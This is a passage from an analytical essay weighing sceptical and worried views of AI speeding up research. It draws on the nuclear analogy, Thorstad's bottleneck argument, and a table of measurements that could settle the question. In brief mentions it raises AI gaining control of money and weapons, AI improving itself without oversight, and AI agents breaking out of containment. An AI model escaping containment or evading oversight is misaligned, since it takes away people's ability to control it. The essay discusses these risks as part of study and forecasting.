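*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) finds the similarity between AI and nuclear weapons in their consequences, not their physics. This seems right, and it limits what we can infer about AI from the bomb. Physicists could calculate how fast uranium would explode, but the formula for research speed above is only bookkeeping. Unlike the bomb, AI has had a long stage in which it was weak, useful and visible to everybody, so people have had more warning about AI in general, though not necessarily about any particular dangerous ability.

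The nuclear comparison is more relevant to the idea of leaving most safety work until powerful AI is almost here, when researchers will know better what they are dealing with. Hatz cites Ord's argument against waiting. Soviet spies obtained key ideas from the wartime bomb programme despite its strict security, so Ord thinks an equally secretive leading AI laboratory would still have rivals close behind it, and therefore little time to spare for safety.

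The history is less discouraging than this suggests, because even with the help of spies the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the Americans, which would be a very long lead in AI. But much of that time went on building factories and reactors. Someone who stole a finished AI model would need computers to run it but nothing comparable to Hanford, and Hatz observes that the release of a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel. This difference strengthens Ord's conclusion.

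### What would settle the disagreement

In December 2026, a careful sceptic can argue better from the slowest steps in research than from a list of tasks that AI fails at, which is no longer reliable evidence. AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, as with code and proofs. It is still poor at inventing methods, and its experiments need expensive chips. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), by the philosopher David Thorstad, adds that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances, and that one slow part can hold back a whole process. Rendall and colleagues count it among the best sceptical papers. If Thorstad is right, AI will speed up research for a while and then be held back by the steps it cannot do. To threaten humanity, it would also need control of money, machines and weapons, which institutions hand over slowly and in public view.

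The best reply is that nearly all of this is true of the present, but the sceptic has not shown how long the bottleneck will last. Machine translation stopped being an example of AI's weakness in about three years, and the games in ARC-AGI-3 stopped being one in eight months. If AI takes over the last steps of research, the pace of research could change sharply after a period in which AI's help seemed modest. Much of the evidence would be inside companies that have reasons to withhold it. The warning time, W, could then be shorter than the preparation time, P, even if the sceptic's best guess about how far off the risk is remains reasonable.

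Epoch AI's test supports the sceptic about autumn 2026, when AI could not run the research alone. But it provides hardly any evidence about 2029, which a government that needs three years to prepare has to think about now.

Makrehchi proposes five tests of whether AI is still progressing normally. He would ask whether past trends still predict its performance, whether it improves itself without human oversight, whether audits keep reducing harm, whether computing power, energy and data still limit it, and whether societies can adapt within years. For each test he describes the kind of result that would suggest a break with normal progress, such as harm growing faster than oversight. But he sets no numerical thresholds, so both sides could interpret the same results in their favour.

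| Measurement | Result that would favour the sceptic | Result that would favour the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing training methods the model has never seen | New models stay near 15% of the human gain for several years | New models match the human methods |
| Research projects that take people weeks | Success stays rare while short tasks become routine | Success on long projects soon follows success on short ones |
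| Progress with computing power held fixed | AI's help makes little difference | Progress still speeds up |
| People's share of the work at AI companies | It levels off well above zero | It keeps falling and research gets faster |
| Break-outs and attacks by AI agents | They become rarer as containment improves | They become more common despite better containment |

Epoch AI could repeat the first test with a new invention every few months if the inventors kept it secret until the models had tried. The next three tests depend mostly on records that only the companies hold. METR's access to Anthropic shows that an outsider can examine such records, and a sceptic who expects them to be reassuring has as much reason as anyone to ask the companies to publish them.
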